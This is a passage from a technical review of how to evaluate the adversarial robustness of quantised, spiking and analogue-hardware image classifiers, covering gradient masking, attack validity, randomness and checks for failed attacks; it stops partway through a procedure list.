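Rounding to 4 bits or more changed robust accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, raising it for one kind of adversarial training and lowering it for the other. At 2 bits, neither kind produced a working network. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on ordinary images while rounding it reduced its accuracy under attack to about 0.1%. Li and colleagues argue that such differences in training procedure explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether quantisation helps or harms robustness.

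Networks with 1-bit weights do seem to be less robust. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and three versions with binary weights. Under the strongest attack on each, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and the binary ones kept between 39.3% and 42.1%. Masking can't explain this gap, because it would make the binary networks look more robust. Rescaling lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points on any of the four networks, so saturation had little effect after adversarial training.

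The loss may come from limited capacity, since a binary weight stores much less information than a full-precision one. Galloway and colleagues' results on MNIST fit this explanation. After PGD training, their smallest binary network kept 67% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3, against 80% for a full-precision network of the same layout. With four times as many filters, both kept about 85%. However, FGSM is too weak an attack to show whether capacity is the cause, and MNIST is an easy dataset.

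A real gain in robustness is most plausible at very small perturbation budgets. At a budget of 1/255, Li and colleagues found that rounding activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 33 points in a network without adversarial training, while rounding weights raised it by 7. Rounding may have erased these small perturbations. But a poor surrogate derivative would produce the same pattern, and none of these studies attacked a low-bit network using surrogates with a range of widths, as Özdenizci and Legenstein did with spiking networks.

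Some recent papers still report large gains without such checks. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), an undefended network trained with rounding kept 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03, while the full-precision version kept 3.2%. The attack was probably weak, because it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained full-precision network only from 78.3% to 74.5%, whereas Li and colleagues' full-precision network lost about 30 points at a similar budget. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports an even smaller drop for a quantised ResNet-18 under gradient attacks, from 88.26% to 87.90%, but attributes the small drop to gradient masking.

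Guesmi and colleagues found that rounding gives little protection against adversarial patches, small squares in which the attacker may change the pixels by any amount. Patches made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 succeeded 84% of the time against a 32-bit ResNet-56 and 75% of the time against a 2-bit one.

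## When does an attack make a network look weaker than it is?

An altered input that obeys the threat model and reliably fools the real network proves a weakness, however crude the attack was. An attack can therefore understate worst-case robustness only if its inputs violate the threat model, or if the evaluator tests them on a different network or miscounts the results.

### Pixel changes that rounding removes

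Attacks on images calculate with fractions, but most image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 100.4, saving the image rounds it back to 100. With a budget below 0.5/255, saving removes every change. Rounding doesn't affect FGSM at 8/255, which moves each value by exactly eight steps. It is more likely to undo attacks that look for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini-Wagner, because they stop just past the point where the label changes.

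Rounding can also push an image over its budget. A budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 steps, so the largest allowed value for a pixel that starts at 100 is 107.905. Rounding gives 108, a change of 0.0314. The evaluator should round to 107 instead and then run the network on the rounded image. None of this applies if the threat model lets the attacker feed fractional values straight into the network.

### Whole events only

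Rounding matters much more for event cameras. Each pixel reports an event only when its brightness rises or falls. Software usually sorts the events into time bins before a spiking network processes them. An integer grid stores the number of events for each pixel, direction of change and time bin, while a binary grid stores only whether there was at least one. PGD might add 0.3 of an event, which no camera can produce. A per-pixel budget makes little sense on a binary grid because every possible change has size 1, so attackers usually count the grid entries they change.

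Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, adapted an image attack that changes few pixels. Their version, SpikeFool, rounds to whole events after every iteration and keeps each entry at 0 or 1. They set a minimum step because the original attack makes tiny changes near the decision boundary, and these may not make any neuron fire. The minimum step raised the success rate from 12.9% to more than 99% on 100 recordings from N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits filmed with an event camera. With it, the attack changed a median of about 260 entries.

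They also ran a 2021 attack by Marchisio and colleagues, which has no such rounding or bounds. It succeeded on 74% of the digits but changed a median of 32,300 entries, almost a quarter of the grid, so its success is poor evidence that small changes can fool the network.

### An attack that flips few entries

Lun and colleagues designed a sparse dynamic attack for binary grids in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. It can only add an event to an empty entry or delete an existing one, and it works as follows:

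1. Compute the gradient with the potential-dependent surrogate, and discard every entry whose only possible flip would help the correct class.
2. Take the ten remaining entries with the largest gradients (20 in the next round, then 30, and so on).
3. Flip each of them separately, run the real network, and keep the flips that reduce the correct class's lead over its closest rival.
4. Repeat until the network misclassifies the input.
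5. Rank the flips by their measured effect, and use a binary search to undo as many of the weakest as possible.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes a tiny change, whereas a flip changes an entry by its full range.

The table shows results for a spiking ResNet-18 on 100 inputs from CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera. The middle columns give success rates in per cent.

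| Attack | Under 200 flips | Under 800 flips | No limit | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-compatible gradient | 0 | 4 | 100 | 2,191 |
| Gumbel-softmax attack | 0 | 0 | 65 | 8,741 |
| SpikeFool | 19 | 70 | 100 | 491 |
| Sparse dynamic attack | 38 | 82 | 100 | 303 |

With no limit on flips, three of the attacks break every input, and the network appears to have no robustness. With fewer than 200 flips, the best attack fails on 62 of the 100 inputs. The network is still fragile, since 800 flips are only 0.24% of the grid, but a success rate measured without a limit doesn't show how fragile it is.

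An attack's success rate can also hide the benefit of a defence if the attack has no limit on the number of changes it makes. Büchel and colleagues adversarially trained a network to recognise hand gestures. SpikeFool, which has no such limit, succeeded on 98.2% of inputs before this training and 97.7% after it. But the median number of events it changed more than tripled, from 438 to 1,434.

### Moving events in time

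Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, studied an attacker who can only move existing events to other time bins. Two events from the same pixel and direction can't share a bin. Each pixel keeps the same number of events, so counting events alone would not reveal the attack. The paper uses three budgets: the largest shift of any event, the sum of all shifts, and the number of events moved. Moving one event by three bins and another by one uses 3, 4 and 2 units of these budgets, respectively.

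The attack learns a probability for each possible move. The forward pass turns these probabilities into a valid input by considering the most probable moves first and making each one only if its target bin is free and the budget allows it. The backward pass uses a blurred version of this input, in which every event is spread over several bins, so the attack applies BPDA to the input instead of the neurons.

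The table gives success rates in per cent for one spiking network design, VGGSNN, on DVS-Gesture. This dataset contains hand gestures recorded in ten time bins.

| Budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Each event moves by at most 1 bin | 96.4 | 65.9 |
| Shifts add up to at most 8,000 bins | 98.5 | 55.0 |
| At most 4,000 events move | 98.9 | 67.4 |

On the binary grid, 4,000 events are about 2.5% of the total. Yu and colleagues suggest that integer grids are more robust because the network responds more smoothly to changes in counts than to isolated events appearing and disappearing.

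Keeping the inputs valid during the search also made the attack stronger. When the forward pass used the blurred inputs, success on the binary grid under the total-shift budget fell from 98.5% to 84.3%. The search optimised inputs that the attacker couldn't submit, and some no longer fooled the network once the attack converted them into whole events.

Budgets for moves and flips are hard to compare. Moving one event on a binary grid empties one entry and fills another, so 400 moves can change as many entries as 800 flips. Counting each move and each flip as one change therefore lets the retiming attack alter up to twice as many entries for the same budget.

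### Success on a smoothed copy or a simulation

Even with a valid input, an evaluator can record a false success by checking it on the wrong network, such as a smoothed copy made to obtain a gradient. An image that fools the copy may not fool the original.

A simulation of a chip can mislead in the same way. Büchel and colleagues computed attacks on a simulated network and then fed the altered gestures to Speck2b, a chip built for spiking networks. Of 777 attacked gestures, 93.28% fooled the simulation and 88.05% fooled the chip. They give several possible reasons for the gap:

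- The chip stores its weights in 8 bits.
- It can drop events when too many arrive at once.
- It processes events in continuous time, while the simulation uses time bins, and converting between the two loses information.

They also left out the deletions that the attack proposed, which were rare. The simulation's 93% overstates how well these particular inputs work on the chip. But an attack designed around the chip's behaviour might succeed more than 88% of the time, so the chip could still be less robust than this test suggests.

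The gap was much larger for some adversarial patches, which are blocks of extra events designed to trigger one chosen label on any input. A patch for the label "arm roll" succeeded 63.6% of the time in simulation but only 5.0% on the chip, which couldn't process all of the patch's events. The patch for "hand clap" did slightly better on the chip (94.0%) than in simulation (90.3%), so a simulation can either overestimate or underestimate how well an attack works on the chip.

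Büchel and colleagues also tried patches of random events. In simulation, random patches triggered "right hand wave" 80.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the designed patch. For "right hand clockwise", the rates were 0% and 87.3%. Being fooled by random patches is a real failure of the network, but it also shows that most of the designed patch's success on "right hand wave" required no optimisation.

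### Attacking an analogue chip directly

The difference between model and device is harder to remove on analogue in-memory chips. These chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing currents through the cells. Writing a weight leaves a small permanent error, so no two chips hold quite the same network. Each read also adds new noise, so even a single chip can give different answers to the same input.

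*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) tested a CIFAR-10 network on such a chip and compared it with a software model of the chip, a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and two full-precision versions. The attacks were PGD and two black-box methods, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes single pixels. All three attacks succeeded least often against the network on the chip.

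That comparison was uneven, however, because Lammie and colleagues attacked every other version directly but tested the chip with images made on its software model. Attackers who don't account for the hardware tend to do worse. Lammie and colleagues cite *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) as earlier evidence of this from simulations. The digital version may therefore have looked weaker than the chip partly because it faced a stronger attack.

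To address this, they ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks, in which the physical chip processes the image at every step of the search. PGD needs the weights, but the chip's actual weights differ from the intended ones. They estimated the actual weights $G$ of each memory array by sending it 2,000 random inputs $x_b$, recording the outputs $y_b$, and solving

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_b \lVert G x_b - y_b \rVert_2 .$$

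They then recorded each layer's inputs and the final scores from the chip, and used these values and the estimated weights to compute the gradient in software. For operations with no derivative, they used the straight-through estimator.

On 1,000 images, these attacks fooled the chip more often than images made on the software model did, but less often than direct attacks fooled the digital version. This is better evidence that the chip has some real robustness, but the lower success rates may still partly reflect weaker attacks. Lammie and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradient over several noisy runs, which is what EOT does. Noise also hampers the black-box attacks, because the chip's scores vary between runs, making it harder to tell whether a small change to the image helped.

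### Nineteen tries at a random network

Randomness can also make a network look weaker than it is. Suppose a network with random input coding errs on 5% of random draws, whatever the image. An evaluator runs 19 attacks on each image and applies the ensemble rule, under which one success is enough. Even if all 19 attacks return the image unchanged, the share of images that count as broken is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62 .$$

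The evaluator would report a 62% success rate for attacks that did nothing. A single attack can produce the same error if it checks the label after every step and stops at the first wrong answer. With 40 steps, it would appear to break 87% of the images.

How much an attack understates a network's robustness depends on how the network's mistakes are spread over the images. All three networks below have the same 5% error rate on a single try.

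| Where the errors fall | One try | At least one error in 19 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every image fails on 5% of draws | 5% | 62% |
| One image in ten fails on half of the draws | 5% | 10% |
| One image in twenty always fails | 5% | 5% |

The evaluator therefore has to submit each unaltered image as many times as its attacked version and compare the two totals, because average accuracy isn't enough to correct the result afterwards.

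The success rate in Lammie and colleagues' tests has a milder form of this problem. They ran the clean image and the attacked image through the chip separately, and counted a success if the first answer was right and the second was wrong. If the chip classifies clean image $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, submitting the same clean image twice gives an expected success rate of roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

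For a network that gets each image wrong on 5% of draws, this is 5%. The effect makes the chip look slightly weaker, so it can't explain why the chip appeared more robust than the digital version.

### May the attacker try again?

The 62% would be a real threat from an attacker who can retry. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, may be able to upload it 19 times and needs only one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) includes this attacker in its threat model. A network that classifies an input correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw classifies it correctly on all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$.

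Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. In one test, resubmitting CIFAR-10 test images steadily lowered the share that the defence classified correctly every time, even with 100 copies per vote. The share did not fall for a version that reused the same noise for every vote, because its answer for each image never changed.

The evaluator therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker gets one, the 62% failure rate is a counting error. If the attacker gets 19, the rate is correct, but the failures still shouldn't be attributed to the attacks, because unaltered images would cause just as many.

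### Testing again on fresh draws

A single wrong answer doesn't prove much about a random network. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that such a network has no fixed set of adversarial examples, since the same image can succeed on one draw and fail on the next. A better procedure separates the search from the scoring:

1. Let the attack use as many random draws as it needs to build and choose its image, then save that image.
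2. Run the real network on the saved image with new random draws.
3. Run it on the unaltered image the same number of times.
4. Report both error rates, and convert them with $1 - p^N$ if the attacker may try $N$ times.

In the 5% example, the network would misclassify both the attacked and the unaltered images on about 5% of fresh draws, so the evaluator would see that the attacks had no effect.

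*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) applied such a re-test to DiffAttack, a published attack. The target was a defence that adds noise to a CIFAR-10 image and removes it with an image generator before classifying the result. The DiffAttack paper had reported a robust accuracy of 46.88%. Du and colleagues ran the attack again, saved the images and measured 55.49% with one fresh random draw per image, and 61.57% when they averaged the network's outputs over 50 draws. They warn that counting the first random failure during an attack exaggerates the attack's success. However, the original test and the re-test used different images, which may explain part of the gap.

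Averaging over more draws can lower robust accuracy as well as raise it. Under Du and colleagues' own stronger attack, robust accuracy fell from 45.69% with one draw to 42.75% with 50. If an attacked image is misclassified on 60% of single draws, a majority vote of 50 will misclassify it about 90% of the time, but if the single-draw rate is 40%, the vote will usually be correct. Averaging also improves accuracy on unaltered images, in this case from 89% to 93%, so it in effect creates a different classifier. If the deployed system uses one draw per image, the evaluator should estimate the error rate of single draws instead of scoring the average.

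Fixing the random seed makes every successful attack repeatable, but the result then applies only to that seed. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in a defence of the same kind. Under the same attack, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Reporting the fixed-noise result for the random defence would have understated its measured robustness by 21 points.

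Some systems draw their random numbers only once, at installation. For these, *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts an input as a success only if it fools at least a chosen share of the installations. If each of 20 installations errs independently on 5% of inputs, the chance that at least ten err on a given input is about one in 100 million. The rule would also suit analogue chips, because each chip has its own permanent errors.

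### Different denominators and unequal attacks

The choice of denominator for the success rate matters most when clean accuracy is low. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained a gesture network against retiming, and its clean accuracy fell to 22.92%, or 66 of 288 test inputs. When each event could move by one bin, the attack caused the network to misclassify 38 of those 66, a success rate of 57.6%. Counting every wrong answer among all 288 inputs would give 90.3%, because it would include the 222 inputs the network misclassified without any attack.

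Compared with an ordinarily trained network of this design, robust accuracy rose only from about 3% to 10%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 23%. The drop in the same attack's success rate, from 96.4% to 57.6%, makes the improvement look larger than it is.

Even with the same denominator, comparing two networks is misleading if one faces a much stronger attack. Lun and colleagues attacked a spiking transformer on ImageNet with PGD at 8/255. The attack succeeded on 2.84% of images when it used RGA's gradient and on 100% with the potential-dependent surrogate. If one group tested this network with the first method and another tested an identical copy with the second, the copy would look far weaker. The 100% would correctly measure the copy's vulnerability, but it would be a mistake to compare it with the other group's 2.84%.

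## How can an evaluator tell a failed attack from a robust network?

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the surrogate gradient was badly chosen, and in both cases the network still labels the image correctly. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to look for indirect signs that the attack went wrong, or try the attack on a network with a known weakness.

### Five warning signs

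Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when a gradient attack works properly, but they warn that the list may not cover every case of gradient masking.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, since an iterative attack can adjust its direction after each step. But on a network of step functions, FGSM has an advantage because it moves every pixel by the full budget at once, which can carry neurons across their thresholds. PGD takes smaller steps, and a misleading surrogate gradient may reverse them before any neuron crosses. Equal results are also suspicious. On Bernhard and colleagues' fully binary network, the basic iterative method's extra steps gained nothing over FGSM, and both attacks left accuracy at 66%.

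A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack. If it does on a spiking network, the surrogate derivative is the first thing to check, since a black-box attack either uses no derivative or takes it from another network. This happened on Lun and colleagues' network at a perturbation size of 2/255, where the black-box Square Attack succeeded about four times as often as the white-box PGD.

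With an unlimited budget, every attack should reach 100% success, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Testing with an unlimited budget therefore exposes a narrow surrogate that gives a zero gradient, since PGD stays at its starting point whatever the budget. The test is less reliable at exposing a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way, because over a long enough path the attack may still succeed by leaving the misleading region or wrecking the image.

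If random search finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack has failed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Each point needs only a forward pass, so the test works on any network of step functions. But random noise is a weak attack, so it will usually expose only gross failures, such as a gradient of zero. If the network uses Poisson coding, which is random, the evaluator also has to re-test each success on fresh draws.

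Finally, a much larger budget should produce many more successes. When Xu and colleagues increased the budget fivefold on the directly trained CIFAR-100 VGG-16, the fast sigmoid surrogate's success rate hardly rose. An evaluator could have seen from this that something was wrong, even without knowing that a better surrogate existed.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks requires a black-box attack that works reasonably well. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) and ZOO, which Bernhard and colleagues used on quantised networks, estimate the gradient from finite differences: they run the network at two nearby points and compare the losses. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, give a version of SPSA that averages over $m$ random directions:

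$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta_j,\,y) - L(x-\alpha\Delta_j,\,y)}{2\alpha}\;\Delta_j .$$

Each direction $\Delta_j$ contains a random +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The attacker can then use the estimate in an ordinary PGD step:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\hat g(x_k))\big).$$

Each direction takes two queries, so using 100 directions per step for 100 steps takes 20,000 queries per image. The estimate is noisy because the measured change in loss mixes the effects of all the pixels. If the loss were linear and its derivatives with respect to the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image all had the same size, 100 directions would give the right sign for only about 57% of those values. The attack can still make progress because the small majority of correct signs adds up over thousands of values.

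ZOO avoids this noise by changing one pixel value at a time. A complete gradient for a CIFAR-10 image then takes 6,144 queries, so attackers usually update only a few values per step.

Both methods have trouble with step functions. For a single neuron whose potential is $u$ above its threshold (or below it, if $u$ is negative), the finite difference is

$$\frac{H(u+\alpha)-H(u-\alpha)}{2\alpha} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2\alpha} & \text{if } -\alpha \le u < \alpha,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

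This is exactly the rectangular surrogate with width $2\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of a surrogate.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the input was 0.3, the budget was 0.25, and the attacker needed to reach neuron A's firing threshold of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the queries at 0.29 and 0.31 give the same loss, so the estimate is zero and the attack stalls. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the queries are at 0.05 and 0.55. The second query makes A fire, so the estimated slope is 2 and the attack succeeds. Neuron B can't mislead this attack because no query within the budget reaches its threshold of 3.3. Finite differences also use the outputs of the complete real network, so they avoid the errors that surrogate slopes accumulate from layer to layer.

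A large network's output is rarely completely flat around an input. Özdenizci and Legenstein's VGG-11 has 286,720 spiking neurons, and changing every pixel will usually push some of them across their thresholds. But a very small $\alpha$ gives the same zero or huge gradient estimates that made ZOO fail on rounded activations, so an evaluator should try values of $\alpha$ up to the full budget as well as the tiny values that suit smooth networks.

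Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels by the full perturbation budget and keeps the change if the loss gets worse for the network, so it doesn't need to estimate a derivative. Such large changes can cross a flat region, but the attack makes no progress when they leave the loss unchanged. A common limit is 5,000 queries per image.

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. They typically start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original as long as the label stays wrong. Any classifier's predicted label changes in steps, so spikes and rounding hinder these attacks less than others, and large output scores do not hinder them at all. Decision-based attacks often need thousands or tens of thousands of queries.

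Özdenizci and Legenstein's results suggest that Square Attack is weaker on spiking networks. At 8/255 with 5,000 queries, it left an adversarially trained ordinary network with 32.99% accuracy and the spiking network converted from it with 50.2%. They interpret this gap as greater black-box robustness. But the strongest white-box attacks left the ordinary network with 16.64% accuracy and the spiking network with 9.19%. The spiking network therefore has at least as many images with an adversarial version within the budget, and Square Attack finds fewer of them. A white-box attack that beats Square Attack is thus less reassuring on a spiking network than on an ordinary one.

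SPSA can also expose gradient masking in differentiable models. Yadav and colleagues used it to check their white-box results on kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. SPSA beat the white-box attack only on a random approximation of a kernel machine with a Laplacian similarity function.

### Images made on another network

Transfer is the black-box check that needs the least computation, because the evaluator only has to run images from one attack through another network. Özdenizci and Legenstein tested each of their converted networks on images from attacks on two others, the ordinary network it was converted from and a second spiking network made from the same ordinary network but fine-tuned with a different random seed. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD at 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

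| Converted network | White-box ensemble | Images from another spiking network | Images from the source network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 13.18 | 42.27 | 29.81 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 19.65 | 52.34 | 38.18 |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 7.64 | 11.88 | 25.52 |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 21.51 | 29.94 | 44.51 |

The white-box ensemble lowers accuracy the most in every row, as it should. The same check would have exposed a weaker evaluation. White-box PGD with only the training surrogate left the CIFAR-10 TRADES network with 62.03% accuracy, while adversarial images from the source network, which require no surrogate, lower it to 38.18%.

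Which source works better depends on the dataset, so an evaluator who tries only one may miss the better one. On CIFAR-10 the ordinary network produced stronger adversarial images, and on the other two datasets the second spiking network did. Özdenizci and Legenstein think this is because they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks with a smaller penalty for changes in a network's output under attack.

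Xu and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer among twelve undefended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.031. They ran four attacks on each pair, using the arctangent surrogate for spiking networks, and reported the highest success rate. The table compares the white-box result for each of four spiking networks with the best transfer result from the other eleven.

| Target | White-box success | Best transfer success | Source of the best transfer |
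|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet, trained on spikes | 92.0% | 15.3% | Spiking VGG-16, trained on spikes |
| VGG-16, trained on spikes | 89.9% | 67.2% | Ordinary ResNet |
| VGG-16, converted, 5 time steps | 60.1% | 98.1% | Ordinary VGG-16 |
| ResNet, converted, 10 time steps | 68.4% | 99.1% | Ordinary ResNet |

Xu and colleagues take the 99.1% as evidence that a converted network keeps the weaknesses of ordinary networks. But the white-box attack on the same network reached only 68.4%, so it must have missed an adversarial version within the budget for roughly 30% of images. The cause may be the attack's settings rather than its surrogate, since APGD with the arctangent succeeded on 94.1% of images against a converted VGG-16 in the same paper's comparison of surrogates.

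Attacks transferred poorly to the SEW-ResNet from every source model. Adversarial images made on ViT-L, a large vision transformer, fooled it only 8.1% of the time, but the white-box attack fooled it on 92.0% of images. Weak transfer may therefore just mean that the two networks make different mistakes, not that the target is robust.

### When a weak attack passes the checks

Any white-box attack that succeeded on more than 15.3% of images would have passed the transfer check on the SEW-ResNet. On the directly trained VGG-16, the transfer rate was 67.2%, so APGD with the fast sigmoid, which succeeded on 17.4% of images, would have failed the check. APGD with the rectangle would have passed with 75.1%, even though APGD with the arctangent reached 94.6%.

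Raising the budget can also fail to expose a weak attack. On the converted VGG-16, the piecewise exponential succeeded on 3.2% of images at the smallest budget and 21.8% at five times that budget. The sigmoid's success rate rose from 5.6% to 41.7%. Both rates rose with every increase in budget, as an evaluator would hope, but at the largest budget each surrogate still failed on more than half of the images on which the arctangent succeeded.

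Gupta and Ajanthan ran three of the checks on binary versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The networks failed two of them: extra PGD steps did not help, and adversarial images made on the full-precision version fooled the networks more often than the white-box attack did. They passed the third, because a larger budget raised the success rate. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random starting point. With a larger budget, the starting point lies further from the image, so the noise alone causes more misclassifications before the attack computes any gradient. Running the test without a random start, or reporting the effect of random noise at each budget, would separate the effect of the noise from that of the gradient steps. The budget check alone would have missed the gradient masking. Rescaling the output scores later showed that masking accounted for practically all of these networks'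 apparent robustness.

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) rely partly on weak transfer to rule out masking in EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that finds and labels objects in photographs. At 8/255, ten-step PGD cut the network's mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042, although 71% of its detections remained. APGD with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left a slightly higher score of 0.056.

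A stronger attack that does less damage looks like a warning sign. Kang and Baek give three reasons for thinking that the gradients are sound:

- Longer attacks removed more detections.
- A modified attack that also disturbed the membrane potentials gained 2.4 percentage points on EMS-YOLO and at most 0.5 on three other spiking detectors.
- Images made on other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO.

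The first reason is the strongest, because the attack minimised the total confidence of the detections rather than the accuracy score, so the number of detections better measures whether extra steps helped. The gain of 2.4 points is small and could be partly noise, since the clean score varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Weak transfer is little evidence, as the SEW-ResNet shows. Kang and Baek also judge transfer by an index that subtracts the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of accuracy lost. This index was −13 or lower, so the transferred images did remove some detections.

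Masking would not undermine their main finding, because PGD had already removed 92% of the detector's accuracy, but it could affect their comparison with the other detectors. They leave query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite (Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks) to future work.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

The warning signs come from comparing one attack with another, while *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives six indicators of problems within a single run. The last column of the table applies these indicators to networks of step functions.

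| Indicator | When it triggers | On a network of step functions |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program reports an error | Catches a surrogate that is too narrow, but not one that points the wrong way |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points very close to the image | Stays silent on a flat region, where the loss does not change at all |
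| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that fails | Applies unchanged |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement | Needs care when the loss never moves |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in but not the real network | Applies to attacks on a smoothed copy or on the source of a converted network |
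| Failed unlimited attack | The attack fails even without a budget | Catches zero gradients and complete saturation |

Evaluators can save computation by running the first two checks and the last on about ten images. The other three checks use the results of the full attack. Pintor and colleagues recommend fixing any problems found by the first two checks before starting the full attack.

Silent successes were common because the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search instead of the best one. Özdenizci and Legenstein used one of those libraries, Torchattacks, with its default settings, so their PGD tests may have discarded some successes and slightly overstated robustness.

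Among the defences that Pintor and colleagues re-tested, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) comes closest to a network of step functions. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever an activation enters or leaves the top group. In the original PGD test, k-WTA kept 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The loss was unstable on all ten images checked, 23% of the attacks had found an adversarial example but not returned it, and 11% had not converged. Even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack failed on four images out of ten.

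Pintor and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, kept the best image found and ran more steps. Accuracy fell to 9%, compared with 35% and 28% under two versions of APGD without these fixes. The indicators for incomplete optimisation and a failed unlimited attack still triggered on some images, so the network's true accuracy under attack may be lower than 9%.

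The unlimited attack can also cast doubt on an evaluation that may be sound. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six published robust classifiers, and for every classifier the unlimited attack failed on at least two images out of ten. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the image may still have searched the permitted neighbourhood well. The result is a good reason to try another loss or another attack, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is wrong.

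They also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers, just as software can pass its tests and still contain bugs. On spiking networks, this is a particular risk with wide surrogates. In the two-neuron example, the surrogate of width 4 gave a non-zero gradient with the wrong sign, and the loss was constant around the image, so neither of the first two indicators would have triggered.

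The evaluator could have caught this with a simple additional test that compares the real loss after a full step along the surrogate gradient with the real loss after an equal step in the opposite direction from the same image. In the example, following the gradient down to 0.05 leaves the loss unchanged, while moving up to 0.55 raises it by 1. If the opposite step often raises the loss more, the surrogate is misleading the attack.

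RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, automates an older warning sign by flagging any evaluation in which the black-box Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do. It would have flagged the evaluation of Lun and colleagues' network. But Pintor and colleagues point out that this check can miss flawed evaluations because black-box search is difficult, and it will miss more of them if step functions slow Square Attack down.

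### Running the loss curve to convergence

The fourth indicator follows the best loss found so far. Let $\hat L^{(n)}$ be the best loss after $n$ steps, counted so that a higher loss is better for the attacker. The indicator is

$$D = \frac{\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}} .$$

If the best loss rises from 1.0 to 3.0 over 100 steps, and the last ten steps contribute 0.05 of that 2.0 increase, $D$ is 2.5%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

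This formula can fail when an attack on a spiking network stalls. If the surrogate is too narrow, the loss never changes, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and $D$ is undefined. The loss curve would be flat, as if the attack had converged, so the evaluator has to confirm that the loss rose. The evaluator should also plot the real network's loss, because an attack can keep raising the loss of a smoothed copy without changing any of the real network's spikes.

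Even when the curve rises and then levels off, the attack may not have reached a maximum, because PGD with a surrogate gradient can circle among a few points without improving. An evaluator can check this with little extra compute by restarting from the best image with a different surrogate. Any further rise shows that the attack had got stuck with the first one.

Robust accuracy can level off as an attack takes more steps, even though a different attack would lower it further. In Özdenizci and Legenstein's tests of SNN-RAT on CIFAR-100, under the full ensemble at 8/255, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 7.76% after 7 steps, 6.04% after 20 and 5.84% after 40. Targeted APGD reduced it to 4.72% with the same set of backward passes.

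### Planting an adversarial image

The most direct check is to give the attack a problem whose answer the evaluator already knows. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, change the last layer of a network so that every tested image is certain to have an adversarial version within the budget. For one test image, the procedure is as follows:

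1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and other random points exactly at its edge.
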